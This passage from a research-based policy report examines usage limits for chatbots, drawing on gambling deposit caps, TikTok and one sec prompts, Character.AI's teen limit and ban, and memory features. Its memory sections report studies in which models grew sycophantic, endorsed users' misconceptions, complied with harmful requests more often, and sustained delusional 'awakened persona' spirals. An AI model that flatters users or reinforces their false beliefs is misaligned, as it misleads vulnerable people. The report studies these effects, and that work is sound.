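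The Netherlands also set its deposit threshold per operator. Since October 2024, operators have had to check whether a customer can afford to deposit more than €700 a month, or €300 for young adults up to 24, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Measures introduced to ensure better protection for online gamblers* (2024). The share of accounts with losses over €1,000 then fell from 4% to 1.2%, while the number of active accounts rose from 1.1 million to 1.19 million, according to Public Gaming's *Dutch gambling operators concerned as regulator reports rise in black market activity*.

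Those figures count accounts, and the regulator's database cannot link accounts that belong to the same person (Kansspelautoriteit's *Measurement of effects on online gambling*, 2026). Someone who used to lose €1,200 on one account and now loses €600 on each of two would drop out of the high-loss group while losing the same amount. The regulator's chair has acknowledged that the number of accounts per player is rising slightly, and that some people may be opening a second account or switching to illegal sites to avoid the income check (Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling*).

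Germany's standard limit of €1,000 a month applies to a person's combined deposits with all licensed operators, and a central computer system called LUGAS keeps the total. Belgium's limit of €200 a week applies to each website separately, according to *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*. Before the German limit worked across operators, *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* surveyed online slots players and found that 42% of those who said they had reached the limit carried on gambling elsewhere. Those players had also been depositing and betting more.

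A central count stops people from avoiding a limit by switching between licensed operators, but it cannot include unlicensed ones. A recent German study estimated that unlicensed sites took about 22% of stakes, according to Focus Gaming News' *German gambling regulator shines light on growing black market in new report*. On those sites, people played longer and more often, staked more per session and lost more per month (Blockchain Research Lab's *Assessing the Black Market for Online Gambling in Germany* (2026)). The sites may encourage heavier gambling, or heavy gamblers may prefer them because the sites have no limit. If the sites are more harmful, *r* in the net-harm formula is above 1 for anyone who moves to them because of the limit.

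Before-and-after tests that follow the same people across operators would settle much of this, but they are hard to find. LUGAS data could make such tests possible, and the German regulator plans to use the data more for evaluation from 2027, according to SBC News (2026).

Researchers could also use bank records, which show payments to every operator a person uses. Ghaharian, Young and Louderback (2025), in *Across the Bettor-Verse*, examined the records of about a million people in the UK and found that the median gambler paid two gambling businesses in 2022. If one business set a limit, the typical gambler would still have an account at the other. Murphy and Muggleton (2025), in *Scaling Up the Evidence*, argue that bank records give a fuller and more objective view than surveys or a single operator's data.

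Banks could also apply the limit. *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2023) reports a survey in which 6 in 10 frequent online gamblers in the UK deposited money from a single bank account. A spending limit on that account would cover every operator they paid from it, licensed or not, if the bank recognised the payments as gambling.

### Prompts and delays that leave the choice to the user

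Weaker measures let users continue past the limit. Since 2023, TikTok has shown teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes of use in a day, and they can continue by entering a passcode. According to internal documents that became public through a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky and were reported on by NPR in October 2024, TikTok's own tests found that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a reduction of 1.4%. Average use was still about 47 minutes over the limit.

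A much shorter interruption has worked better. The app one sec makes people wait a few seconds whenever they open an app they have chosen to restrict, such as Instagram, and then asks whether they still want to open it. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) analysed data from 280 users over six weeks. Users closed the restricted app after the delay in 36% of cases. By the sixth week, they tried to open restricted apps 37% less often than in the first.

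TikTok's prompt interrupts people while they are watching, whereas one sec interrupts them before the first video, when they have less to give up. But the comparison also favours one sec because everyone in that study had installed it themselves, presumably to use their phone less. The field data had no control group and measured how often people opened apps, not how long they stayed.

In a separate online experiment with 500 people, the same researchers tested each part of the interruption individually. Offering a way out had the largest effect, the delay had a smaller one, and a message encouraging people to reflect did little. Similarly, in the Norwegian trial, adding a logout button made players more likely to do something other than wait for the countdown to end, and those who logged out stayed away longest. The button made it easy for them to stop, though they may already have wanted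 to.

Few gamblers set themselves a limit. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a research review, describes a study of almost 50,000 gamblers in which only 1.31% used a tool to set a limit in advance. The heavy gamblers among them cut their spending more than those who set no limit. In an Australian trial, messages encouraging customers to set a deposit limit raised the proportion who did so from 0.08% to 0.71%.

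### What makes a limit work, and how chatbots compare

No experiment has varied all the relevant features in a single product, so comparing these cases can only suggest which ones matter. A limit that people can dismiss does little unless they wanted it. TikTok showed teenagers a prompt they had not asked for and most evidently carried on, whereas people who installed the app one sec often took the chance to stop. Some hard limits are also easier to dismiss than they look. *What do they say they are doing?*, an analysis of Swedish gambling operators' plans for protecting customers, found that operators often let customers exceed a limit if they say they can afford it.

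The Norwegian pauses and the Chinese rules suggest that compulsory limits can change the behaviour of people who have not asked for them, at least while the limits last. How much behaviour changes depends on the ways people can get round the limits. In Sweden they could switch to another operator, and in China they could use a parent's identity. Closing one route makes the others more important, as Germany's unlicensed sites show. Compulsion alone is not enough, because South Korea's ban was also compulsory and had almost no effect on the average teenager.

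Chatbot users, like online gamblers, can switch to a competitor in seconds, and switching chatbots is often easier. A new casino account in Germany requires a deposit that LUGAS can count. Many chatbots are free, some need no account, and people can run some models on their own computers. No system adds up a person's hours across chatbot companies, and time is harder to total than money because it leaves no bank record. A daily limit at one company is therefore closer to the Swedish cap than to the German one.

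The Chinese limits may also have worked better because the most popular games there are team games, and the rules lock out all of a teenager's friends at the same time. A teenager who borrows a parent's account on a Tuesday may find nobody their own age to play with. Wang found that in boarding schools even 18-year-olds, whom the limit did not cover, were less likely to play daily, perhaps because their younger classmates had stopped. Chatbot users don't need anyone else to be online, so someone who gets round a limit loses nothing by being the only one.

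Attachment could make chatbot users less likely than gamblers to switch services when they reach a limit. Online slot machines are much alike, but a person who has spent months talking to a particular companion may not want a different one. They might wait for the limit to reset, which would make a limit set by a single company more effective for the most attached users. But they might also copy the character into another service, as one participant in the chat-log research did between conversations.

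The gambling trial is the best evidence that a forced pause can lengthen the time before someone returns, and there is no obvious reason why this should apply only to gambling. A 15-minute pause late at night might therefore lead some chatbot users to go to bed. But it would not stop long-conversation drift, because the context is unchanged when the user returns.

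## Character.AI's two-hour limit and ban for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, and on 25 November it banned them from such chats. The ban probably reduced harm on Character.AI itself, but teenagers could stay by passing as adults or move to another chatbot. There is little evidence on how many did so, and the ban could have done more harm than good overall if the heaviest users moved to a worse service.

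### From lawsuits to a ban

On Character.AI, people chat with characters that they or other users have created. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) links his death to a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the characters. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that the chatbot had made a 14-year-old boy emotionally dependent and encouraged his suicidal thoughts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). More families sued over the following year. Kentucky's attorney general sued in January 2026 and also cited a child's death in Colorado, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

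Character.AI and Google settled lawsuits that same month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. The settlements did not resolve whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

Character.AI tried softer measures before the ban. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes a reminder for all users after an hour of chat and plans for parental controls. When it announced the ban, the company cited questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, also pointed to OpenAI's admission that long conversations can become unpredictable (CCStartup).

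The two-hour limit applied immediately, but it was probably too high to affect a typical user. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) cites two company figures for the average user's daily time, 75 minutes and about two hours. It also mentions reports of 14-year-olds who chatted for more than seven hours in a day. The limit would have cut their time that day by at least five hours.

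Character.AI planned to lower the limit gradually until the ban, according to Fortune (2025). However, Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that for most under-18s the reduction began only in the week the company started cutting them off. Many teenagers may therefore have gone from two hours of chat to none within days.

Those four weeks were a rare chance to study a daily limit on a chatbot. Character.AI could have compared 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds, as Wang did for the Chinese gaming limits, to see whether the younger group chatted less late at night or just used up its two hours earlier in the day.

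### How the company checked ages and what replaced chat

Character.AI developed a model that estimates a user's age partly from the types of characters the user chooses (TechYes, *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*). The company also planned to consider users' conversations and other activity on the platform (Edwards (2025), *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*). It planned to use outside services such as Persona as well, and to ask for a face scan or government ID if the other methods were not enough (TechBriefly (2025)).

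If the system mistakes an adult for a child, the adult has to prove their age or lose access. A teenager it mistakes for an adult can keep chatting, probably without the restrictions that Character.AI had placed on teenagers' chats, and could end up with a riskier version of the service than before. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that the announcement raised questions about age checks even as child safety advocates praised it.

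It is also unclear how many minors the company had to find. In October 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general told a court that people had created more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, and that more than 2.1 million of them, about 10%, had a declared age under 18. But Blake and colleagues found a much higher share among 4,172 people who introduced themselves on Character.AI's official server on Discord, a group-chat service. Half gave an age from 13 to 17 and a third gave no age, so minors made up about three-quarters of those who gave one.

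The gap is consistent with the attorneys general's argument that Character.AI probably classed many minors as adults, although Discord members may be younger than other users and some of the accounts in the court figures may have been inactive. If Character.AI did misclassify many minors, much of the ban's effect depended on how well the new model could identify them.

Character.AI replaced open-ended chat for teenagers with a feature called Stories. The user picks characters and a genre, writes or generates a short premise, then chooses from set options to decide what happens next, according to Synnistry's *Character AI Bans Open Chats for Teen Users*, an opinion piece that welcomes the change. Set options leave little room for a teenager to confide in a character, or for the two to build a false belief together, but they do not by themselves reduce the hours a teenager spends on the app.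 The Kentucky Attorney General objected in his complaint that the company had removed only open-ended chat and left other harmful features in place.

### What young people did with the characters

Blake and colleagues describe in detail what under-18s lost because of the ban. They observed the Discord server for eight months, analysed 148 posts by self-described minors along with the introductions, and grouped the uses by what the young person was looking for.

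They call comfort-seeking "restoration". Young people made characters to reassure them about exams, periods or breakups, and one user's favourite was a "moving therapist". "Exploration" covers play and creative work, such as acting out adventures or developing stories for the writing site Wattpad. One teenager had developed a three-book plot. In "transformation", young people used characters to explore who they were, for instance by making a therapist for closeted transgender people or a copy of themselves.

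Of the 2,110 users who gave an age under 18, 59% had created at least one character. Many moved between characters as their favourite shows and games changed. They might find it easy to switch to another service, but they might also be content with a writing site or a multiplayer game, because they liked the story rather than a particular character.

These playful uses still caused some harm. Young users complained that characters kept pursuing romance, even when the user was playing a child or the character's sibling. In a poll that users organised in March 2025, 57% of about 4,000 respondents chose 17 as the minimum age for using Character.AI unsupervised.

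Blake and colleagues stopped collecting data eight months before the ban. People who join a product's official fan server are also probably fonder of it than most users. In Child Magazines' *How do teens really use AI companions?* (2026), the researchers regret that the ban also ended the creative and playful experiments they had documented. Their data support the claim that teenagers valued these uses, but do not show whether those teenagers found something else after November.

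Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, reached a similar conclusion about users of all ages. They examined 2,468 character descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts, also from before the ban, and found that people often wanted romantic role-play or a shared fantasy story more than a companion. But they also gathered 830 posts on self-described addiction, and someone who uses a chatbot for fiction can still be unable to stop.

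### Overreliance and objections to broad restrictions

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (September 2026), Namvarpour, Chang and Razi studied teenagers who relied heavily on chatbots. They searched 260 Reddit forums for posts about attachment, overuse and recovery, then used a language model to pick out posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's attributions to teenagers were correct, but it missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts.

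The final collection contained 3,930 posts about several chatbots, including Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT. In 1,730 of them, users described problems such as guilt, trouble at school, excessive screen time or loss of control. In 1,553, they described the chatbot as support that was always available. Some posts fell into both groups. Because the researchers had searched for words connected with dependence, these numbers do not measure how common overreliance is among teenagers.

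Some of the accounts describe the kind of use that a daily limit is supposed to prevent. One user chatted almost every day at the expense of sleep, schoolwork and friends. Another kept using the chatbot instead of studying for upcoming exams. But a third had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. An outage cuts users off without notice, as an immediate ban would, so this suggests that a sudden ban can distress the people who depend most on the service.

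Users also objected to broad age restrictions. One argued that many teenagers use these apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard times, not mainly for sexual content. Another wanted sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material, but not a complete ban. A minor who had relied on an app to manage their mental health could no longer use it because of their age. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that people can support stronger protection for minors and still consider an abrupt, total restriction harmful. They connect this with users' wish for alternatives and time to adjust.

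These objections deserve some weight because the users know what the chatbot did for them. The users are less reliable judges of whether it was good for them overall, because people who depend on a service tend to defend it. The posts are also anonymous, and the researchers inferred the writers' ages.

### Where teenagers went after the ban

When the ban was announced, SiliconANGLE forecast that about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users would leave the app. That figure looks like an estimate of how many users were minors, and minors could still stay for Stories. Researchers would have to follow the same teenagers across services before and after November 2025 to measure displacement.

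The evidence on what teenagers did next is much weaker than that.

| Possible response | Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chatting on Character.AI | The attorneys general told the court that users can get round the ban. Blake and colleagues noted that signing up with a false age was easy before it. | It is possible, but neither source counts the users who did it. The attorneys general are also in a dispute with the company. |
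| Move to another companion app | Reddit users discuss alternatives and describe copying or rebuilding characters. | Some users move or consider it, but the posts do not show how many moved because of the ban. |
| Move to a general chatbot | Some teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection used ChatGPT for support. | Teenagers use general chatbots this way, but this does not show that they came from Character.AI. |
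| Stop, or do something offline | One Reddit user left a platform after it restricted their account and asked for a face scan. | At least one person left, but we do not know what they did next. |
| Feel grief or distress | Jones cites interviews in *The Wall Street Journal* with upset young "power users". | The distress was real for some, but the newspaper chose its interviewees and they may not be typical. |

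Reddit users show a lot of interest in switching apps. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, found one topic about the limitations of apps and moving between them in ten forums, and another about alternatives in eight. One of these forums is called CharacterAIrunaways. People also leave such apps because of filters, faults or price, so the discussions are not evidence that users are responding to the age ban.

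Attachment seems to drive some users to great lengths to continue their chats, and to make others unwilling to accept a substitute. One person in Namvarpour and colleagues' study copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. Another used an AI coding tool to build a replacement platform because they found waiting for access intolerable. A third could have recreated a character elsewhere but thought it would not feel like the same companion.

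Teenagers who move to another app may find something worse. A user in *Technically Love* tried Chai, a rival app, and described the first chat as "horrible" because the character said he was a paedophile. The user then asked for a better alternative. One post isn't enough to conclude that Chai is more dangerous than Character.AI, where users had similar complaints, but it shows why the quality of the alternatives matters.

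Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s gives a rough idea of how many teenagers might keep their access to Character.AI. In March 2026, the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, surveyed 1,050 Australians aged 12 to 15. More than 60% of those who had accounts before the ban could still use at least one of the platforms, according to Fortune (2026). About two-thirds of young users said the platforms had taken no action against their old accounts. The comparison is loose because teenagers have friends on social media, which gives them more reason to stay, and Character.AI may have enforced its rules more or less strictly than those platforms did.

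Teenagers also lost access to one alternative in January 2026, when Meta paused their use of its AI characters (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). This may have led more teenagers to give up companion chatbots, but those who kept looking had fewer large companies to choose from and may have been more likely to end up using a small app with weaker safeguards.

### How many would have to move before the ban does harm

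Under the net-harm formula, *H* × (1 − *s* × *r*), the ban would backfire if *s* × *r* were greater than 1. Here *s* is the share of minors' open-ended chat, weighted by harm, that continues under a false age or on another service, and *r* is how harmful that chat is after the ban compared with before.

The ban increases total harm if *s* × *r* is greater than 1. If 80% of the activity continues, that activity has to become more than 1.25 times as harmful on average for total harm to rise. The threshold is about 1.7 times if 60% continues and about 3.3 times if 30% continues.

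Character.AI's poor record makes it less likely that the alternatives are much worse. The attorneys general cite an assessment by Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation, that rated Character.AI an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers. General-purpose chatbots may be safer than a romantic character, although the 16-year-old in California who died in 2025 had been talking to ChatGPT.

But an average can hide what happens to the users most at risk. In an example with invented figures, 30% of minors pass as adults and face the same risk as before, 20% move to a companion app that is twice as harmful, 20% move to a general chatbot that is half as harmful, and 30% stop. The table starts with 100 units of harm and compares two assumptions about who moves.

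| What the minor does | Share of minors | Relative harm afterwards | Harm left if all began at equal risk | Original harm if risk is uneven | Harm left if risk is uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes as an adult on Character.AI | 30% | 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Moves to a worse companion app | 20% | 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Moves to a general chatbot | 20% | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Stops using chatbots | 30% | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
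| **Total** | **100%** | | **80** | **100** | **115** |

If all the teenagers start at equal risk, the ban prevents 20 units of harm. The companion apps would have to be three times as harmful as Character.AI to cancel this benefit. But if the 20% who move to those apps are already at higher risk and account for 40% of the original harm, the ban adds 15 units of harm, even though the same number of teenagers move to the same places.

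The second assumption is plausible. The Chinese teenagers who borrowed or rented accounts had been playing for longer than other heavy gamers, and Swedish problem gamblers were more likely than other gamblers to increase their play at other casinos after reaching the deposit cap. But the most attached chatbot users may refuse a substitute, in which case less harm would shift than in this example.

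Two of the other assumptions could also be too favourable to the ban. A teenager who passes as an adult may face more risk than before, because the restrictions for teenagers no longer apply. If the relative harm for this group were 1.5 instead of 1, the ban would prevent only 5 units even with equal risk. Teenagers who stop may also still be harmed, since some lose a source of support without replacing it.

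The ban seems more likely to have reduced total harm than increased it, because at least some teenagers presumably stopped and the service they left was already risky. This is a judgement based on plausible values rather than a measured result, and the reduction could be small. Keeping the two-hour limit would have prevented less harm among those who stayed, but would also have given teenagers less reason to lie about their age or look for another app.

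### The bankruptcy and the future of the ban

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and did not mention the ban.

Character.AI was losing money well before the ban. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures that 404 Media took from the court filings. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

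The ban may have reduced revenue from subscriptions and advertising, but showing this would require separate figures for minors and adults. The company's financial troubles also make later usage figures hard to interpret. Character.AI had about 184 million website visits a month when the ban began, according to Jones. The company introduced advertising in mid-2025, added in-app purchases in early 2026, and switched to cheaper AI models to save money. Any of these changes could have driven adults away, so a fall in visits would not show that teenagers had left because of the ban.

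On 2 December 2026, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Colin Adams, by then chief executive, said the platform would continue under an owner committed to its safety standards. The attorneys general had warned in October that the ban was voluntary and a buyer could reverse it. They wanted any buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats and check ages with more than a self-declared birthdate.

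## Limiting what a chatbot remembers

A turn limit protects against drift only to the extent that the chatbot forgets earlier conversations. In early 2023, Bing Chat kept nothing from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT can now remember past chats, so if someone starts a new chat after forty turns about a secret code, ChatGPT may still refer to the code.

In experiments, several models agreed with users more readily when given short notes about them than when given the whole conversation. But memory can also make a chatbot safer by preserving warning signs.

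### What each kind of memory keeps

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how memory usually works in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Instructions that outsiders have extracted from these products suggest that the software adds stored notes about the user to the context at the start of each conversation. The model then reads the notes as it would read earlier messages.

The table uses ChatGPT as the example and draws on OpenAI's help page and on OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work*.

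| Kind of memory | What it holds | What switching it off does | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Separate facts that the user asked ChatGPT to keep or that it picked out itself | Stops their use, and also stops ChatGPT from consulting past chats | The facts themselves, until the user deletes them |
| Retrieval from past chats | Details that ChatGPT looks up when they seem relevant | OpenAI schedules the derived information for deletion within 30 days | The chats and any saved memories |
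| Automatic summary | An overview of the user that ChatGPT keeps updating | "Delete and turn off memory" deletes what the summary shows | The chats it came from |
| The user's own copies | Transcripts, summaries or persona descriptions in a file or another app | No memory setting reaches copies kept outside ChatGPT | Everything |

Switching memory off does not delete its contents. If a user keeps the old chats and later switches memory back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from those chats. To remove a belief completely, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from, and any file or connected app that repeats it. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes future references less likely.

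A temporary chat is simpler because it never adds to memory. But it can still use existing memories unless the user chooses the unpersonalised version before starting. If a company wanted a turn limit to clear the old material, it could make the unpersonalised version the default after a forced restart.

### Whether memory makes models more agreeable

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 American college students to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then condensed each student's conversation into a memory profile.

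Five models gave advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged the original posters to be in the wrong, so a reply counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user had done anything wrong. The figures in the last two columns are approximate because each is the model's starting rate plus the estimated effect of the context.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | With two weeks of conversation | With a memory profile |
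|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 42% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 38% | 69% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | 77% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 86% | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

For the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from. A turn limit that cleared the conversation but kept such a profile would leave the larger cause of excessive agreement in place.

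The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may raise agreement more than the information about the user does. Conversations that had nothing to do with the user also raised agreement, by 9 percentage points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The researchers had to build their own profiles because outsiders cannot test the memory features of commercial chatbots directly, so ChatGPT's own memory could have a larger or smaller effect.

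Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found a more specific cause in *Recalling Too Well*. They generated short conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then ran them through three commercial memory systems that extract notes from chats. Models then answered a related question, given either the full conversation or only the extracted notes. The researchers counted how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to the user's wrong answer.

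On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and between 18.1% and 41.2% of the time with the notes, depending on the memory system. On science and medical questions the rise was much smaller, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. Delusions are not much like either kind of question, so it is hard to know which result is the better guide for them.

The notes tended to keep the user's claim and drop the chatbot's objection to it. With Mem0, the system that did worst on moral questions, the rate was similar whether the chatbot had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but fell to 6.9% after the user admitted the mistake. In Shnaidman's tests, where the whole argument stayed in the context, a retraction rarely helped. Extraction may handle retractions better because it records the user's new view without the earlier argument.

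However, someone in a delusional spiral is unlikely to retract anything. If the chatbot begins to question the user's belief on the fortieth turn and the user rejects the criticism, a system like Mem0 might carry the belief into the next chat without the criticism. Restarting the chat would then remove the one useful thing the chatbot had contributed.

Stored views can also improve answers. When the user was right, memory corrected 72% to 87% of the answers to moral questions that a model had first got wrong. So the main problem is that memory gives the user's existing beliefs more weight, rather than that it makes models worse.

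Memory can also make a chatbot's answers to factual questions less accurate. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a misleading memory before a factual question. In one example, the memory was that the user had learned at school that the Great Wall can be seen from space. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the worst affected of three models, fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

*PersistBench* reports the most alarming figure: with memories in the context, the median model out of 18 failed about 97% of the tests for sycophancy. This figure doesn't measure how often memory spoils ordinary chats, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that were likely to cause failures, and they counted a test as failed if any one of three replies went wrong. The results are more useful for comparisons. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of the tests,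 and failures fell substantially without the memories.

Memory can also make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that chatbots with harmless memories of a user complied with such requests more often than chatbots with no memory. Detailed memories weakened safety more than abstract ones, and Mem0, which stores fairly abstract notes, weakened it least. But Mem0 also produced the most sycophancy in Bensal's moral tests. Storing less detail may preserve refusals while removing objections that would have made the chatbot less likely to agree with the user.

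### When memory makes replies safer

Some advice is dangerous only for particular people. Advice on fasting that carries little risk for a healthy adult, for example, can seriously endanger someone with an eating disorder. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI judge rated the replies in 15,555 health conversations twice, first in isolation and then with what the user had revealed in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations rated safe in isolation were rated unsafe when the judge had that history.

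The histories contained useful warnings, but a model with access to them might not use them. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added up to five facts about the user to a request for advice. For highly vulnerable users, the average safety score rose from 3 to almost 4 on a seven-point scale, which still left the advice well short of safe.

A memory built only for safety seems to do better. OpenAI's safety notes carry signs of suicidal or violent intent from one chat to the next. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases about harming others. The tests were deliberately hard, and OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, so we can't tell how many unsafe replies remained. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary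 replies written with and without the notes.

A chatbot's general memory is less reliable after a crisis. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) modelled simulated users on the chat histories of 22 people and had each simulated user talk to an assistant with memory for 60 sessions. Halfway through, most of the simulated users disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or acute anxiety, while a comparison group did not.

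In 14,256 simulations, the assistant rarely gave plainly unproductive advice, but it often recommended steps before the user seemed ready and frequently left out follow-up and planning that clinicians would expect. It gave premature advice less often when the user brought up the crisis again. Evidently, a chatbot can remember a disclosure and still not ask how the person is doing.

A chatbot's old memories can delay help. *MemEvoBench* (2026) includes a case where a user has woken up feeling heavy and unmotivated for six weeks. The chatbot may recall its earlier reassurance and use it to play down symptoms that have since worsened.

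### ChatGPT's memory expansion in April 2025

On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, rather than only saved memories. Paying users got the change first, and free users got a lighter version with short-term continuity from 3 June, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, updated as the feature changed). Willison (2025) thought the change made "a huge difference" because ChatGPT could now behave as if it recalled earlier chats.

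Reports of delusional spirals became common around the same time. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, for people who believed they had "awakened" a persona in their chatbot. Nearly all of these cases began with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o, and some users named the memory expansion as a contributing cause.

But the surge that Lopez describes started at the beginning of April, before the expansion, so Lopez considers an update to GPT-4o on 27 March the more likely cause. OpenAI may have been testing the memory feature on some users by then, but Lopez doubts that the test was large enough to explain the surge. The starting date is also uncertain, because one reader who commented on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* disputed the claim that nothing like this happened before 2025.

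Another update, on 25 April, made GPT-4o so sycophantic that OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It also changed how the model used memory, so its other effects are hard to separate from those of memory. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but said it had no evidence of a broad increase.

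Two well-known cases do not depend much on the expansion. The 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025 had been talking to ChatGPT for months, so nearly all of his conversations came before the expansion. Jain and colleagues mention a man who became convinced over a 300-hour conversation that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. If that was one conversation, its own context could have sustained the belief without memory.

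OpenAI could have learned more from the staggered release. Between 10 April and 3 June, only paying users had the new memory feature. If the memory feature was a major cause of delusional spirals, signs of delusion should have increased more among paying users than among free users over those eight weeks. Paying users probably chat more, so the comparison would need to account for earlier trends in both groups.

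### How users bring a persona back

Users can restore an old conversation even when the chatbot has no memory. The participant in the chat-log research who pasted a ritual message into new conversations did this alone, but Lopez found people doing it together. They share "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a certain kind of persona in any chat. They also make "spores", longer records that define one persona so that it can continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Some guides to doing this are detailed enough for people with no technical skills, and the chatbot's own replies often suggested moving the persona.

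A model tends to continue in the style of the text in its context, including a pasted description of a persona. This explains the copying without assuming that these personas have interests of their own, as Lopez does in calling them parasitic.

Seed text does not always restore a persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT after the release of GPT-5, and about half produced the right sort of persona. This was an informal test with a single judge, but it suggests that the result depends on the model as well as the text, and that a company could make restoration harder by training its models not to take up such roles.

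The user's beliefs are harder to reset. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses more than 390,000 messages from 19 people, apparently the same logs as the earlier research on delusional spirals. People had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, whereas the chatbot's influence on them lasted longer. The data are observational, so the pattern may have other causes. But if the chatbot does have the longer-lasting influence, a reset clears only the chatbot's side of the exchange, which was already quick to change.

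When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users who were attached to it lost the model itself, and some joined a campaign called Keep4o. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written with AI assistance, also mentions death threats against OpenAI employees. This is weak evidence, and it concerns the angriest users. The campaign shows that people were attached to the model, but not how many rebuilt their chatbot's persona on another model or whether they were satisfied with the copy.

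Nobody knows how common restoration is. Lopez searched for people who posted publicly about their personas, so the search missed people who lost interest after a reset or never posted. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* appears to describe the same search, so it is not independent confirmation. Lopez reports that psychosis was the exception and many cases were fairly benign, although most seemed harmful to the user.

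A memory limit only slows down a determined user, who can save a file and paste it into the next chat. People who won't do this stand to benefit more, because without memory their next chat starts fresh by default.

### Narrower limits on memory

A company could give a chatbot only the memories relevant to the current question, rather than all of them or none. Pulipaka and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. One was a strict filter that kept only memories worded much like the question. It cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, so the chatbot lost nearly all of its continuity.

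A less strict filter, in which a second model chose the memories, kept most of the benefit of remembering. Failures to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%, and unrelated memories affected answers in 31% of tests instead of 50%. Sycophancy hardly changed, as one would expect, because a user's belief in a secret code is highly relevant to a question about the code.

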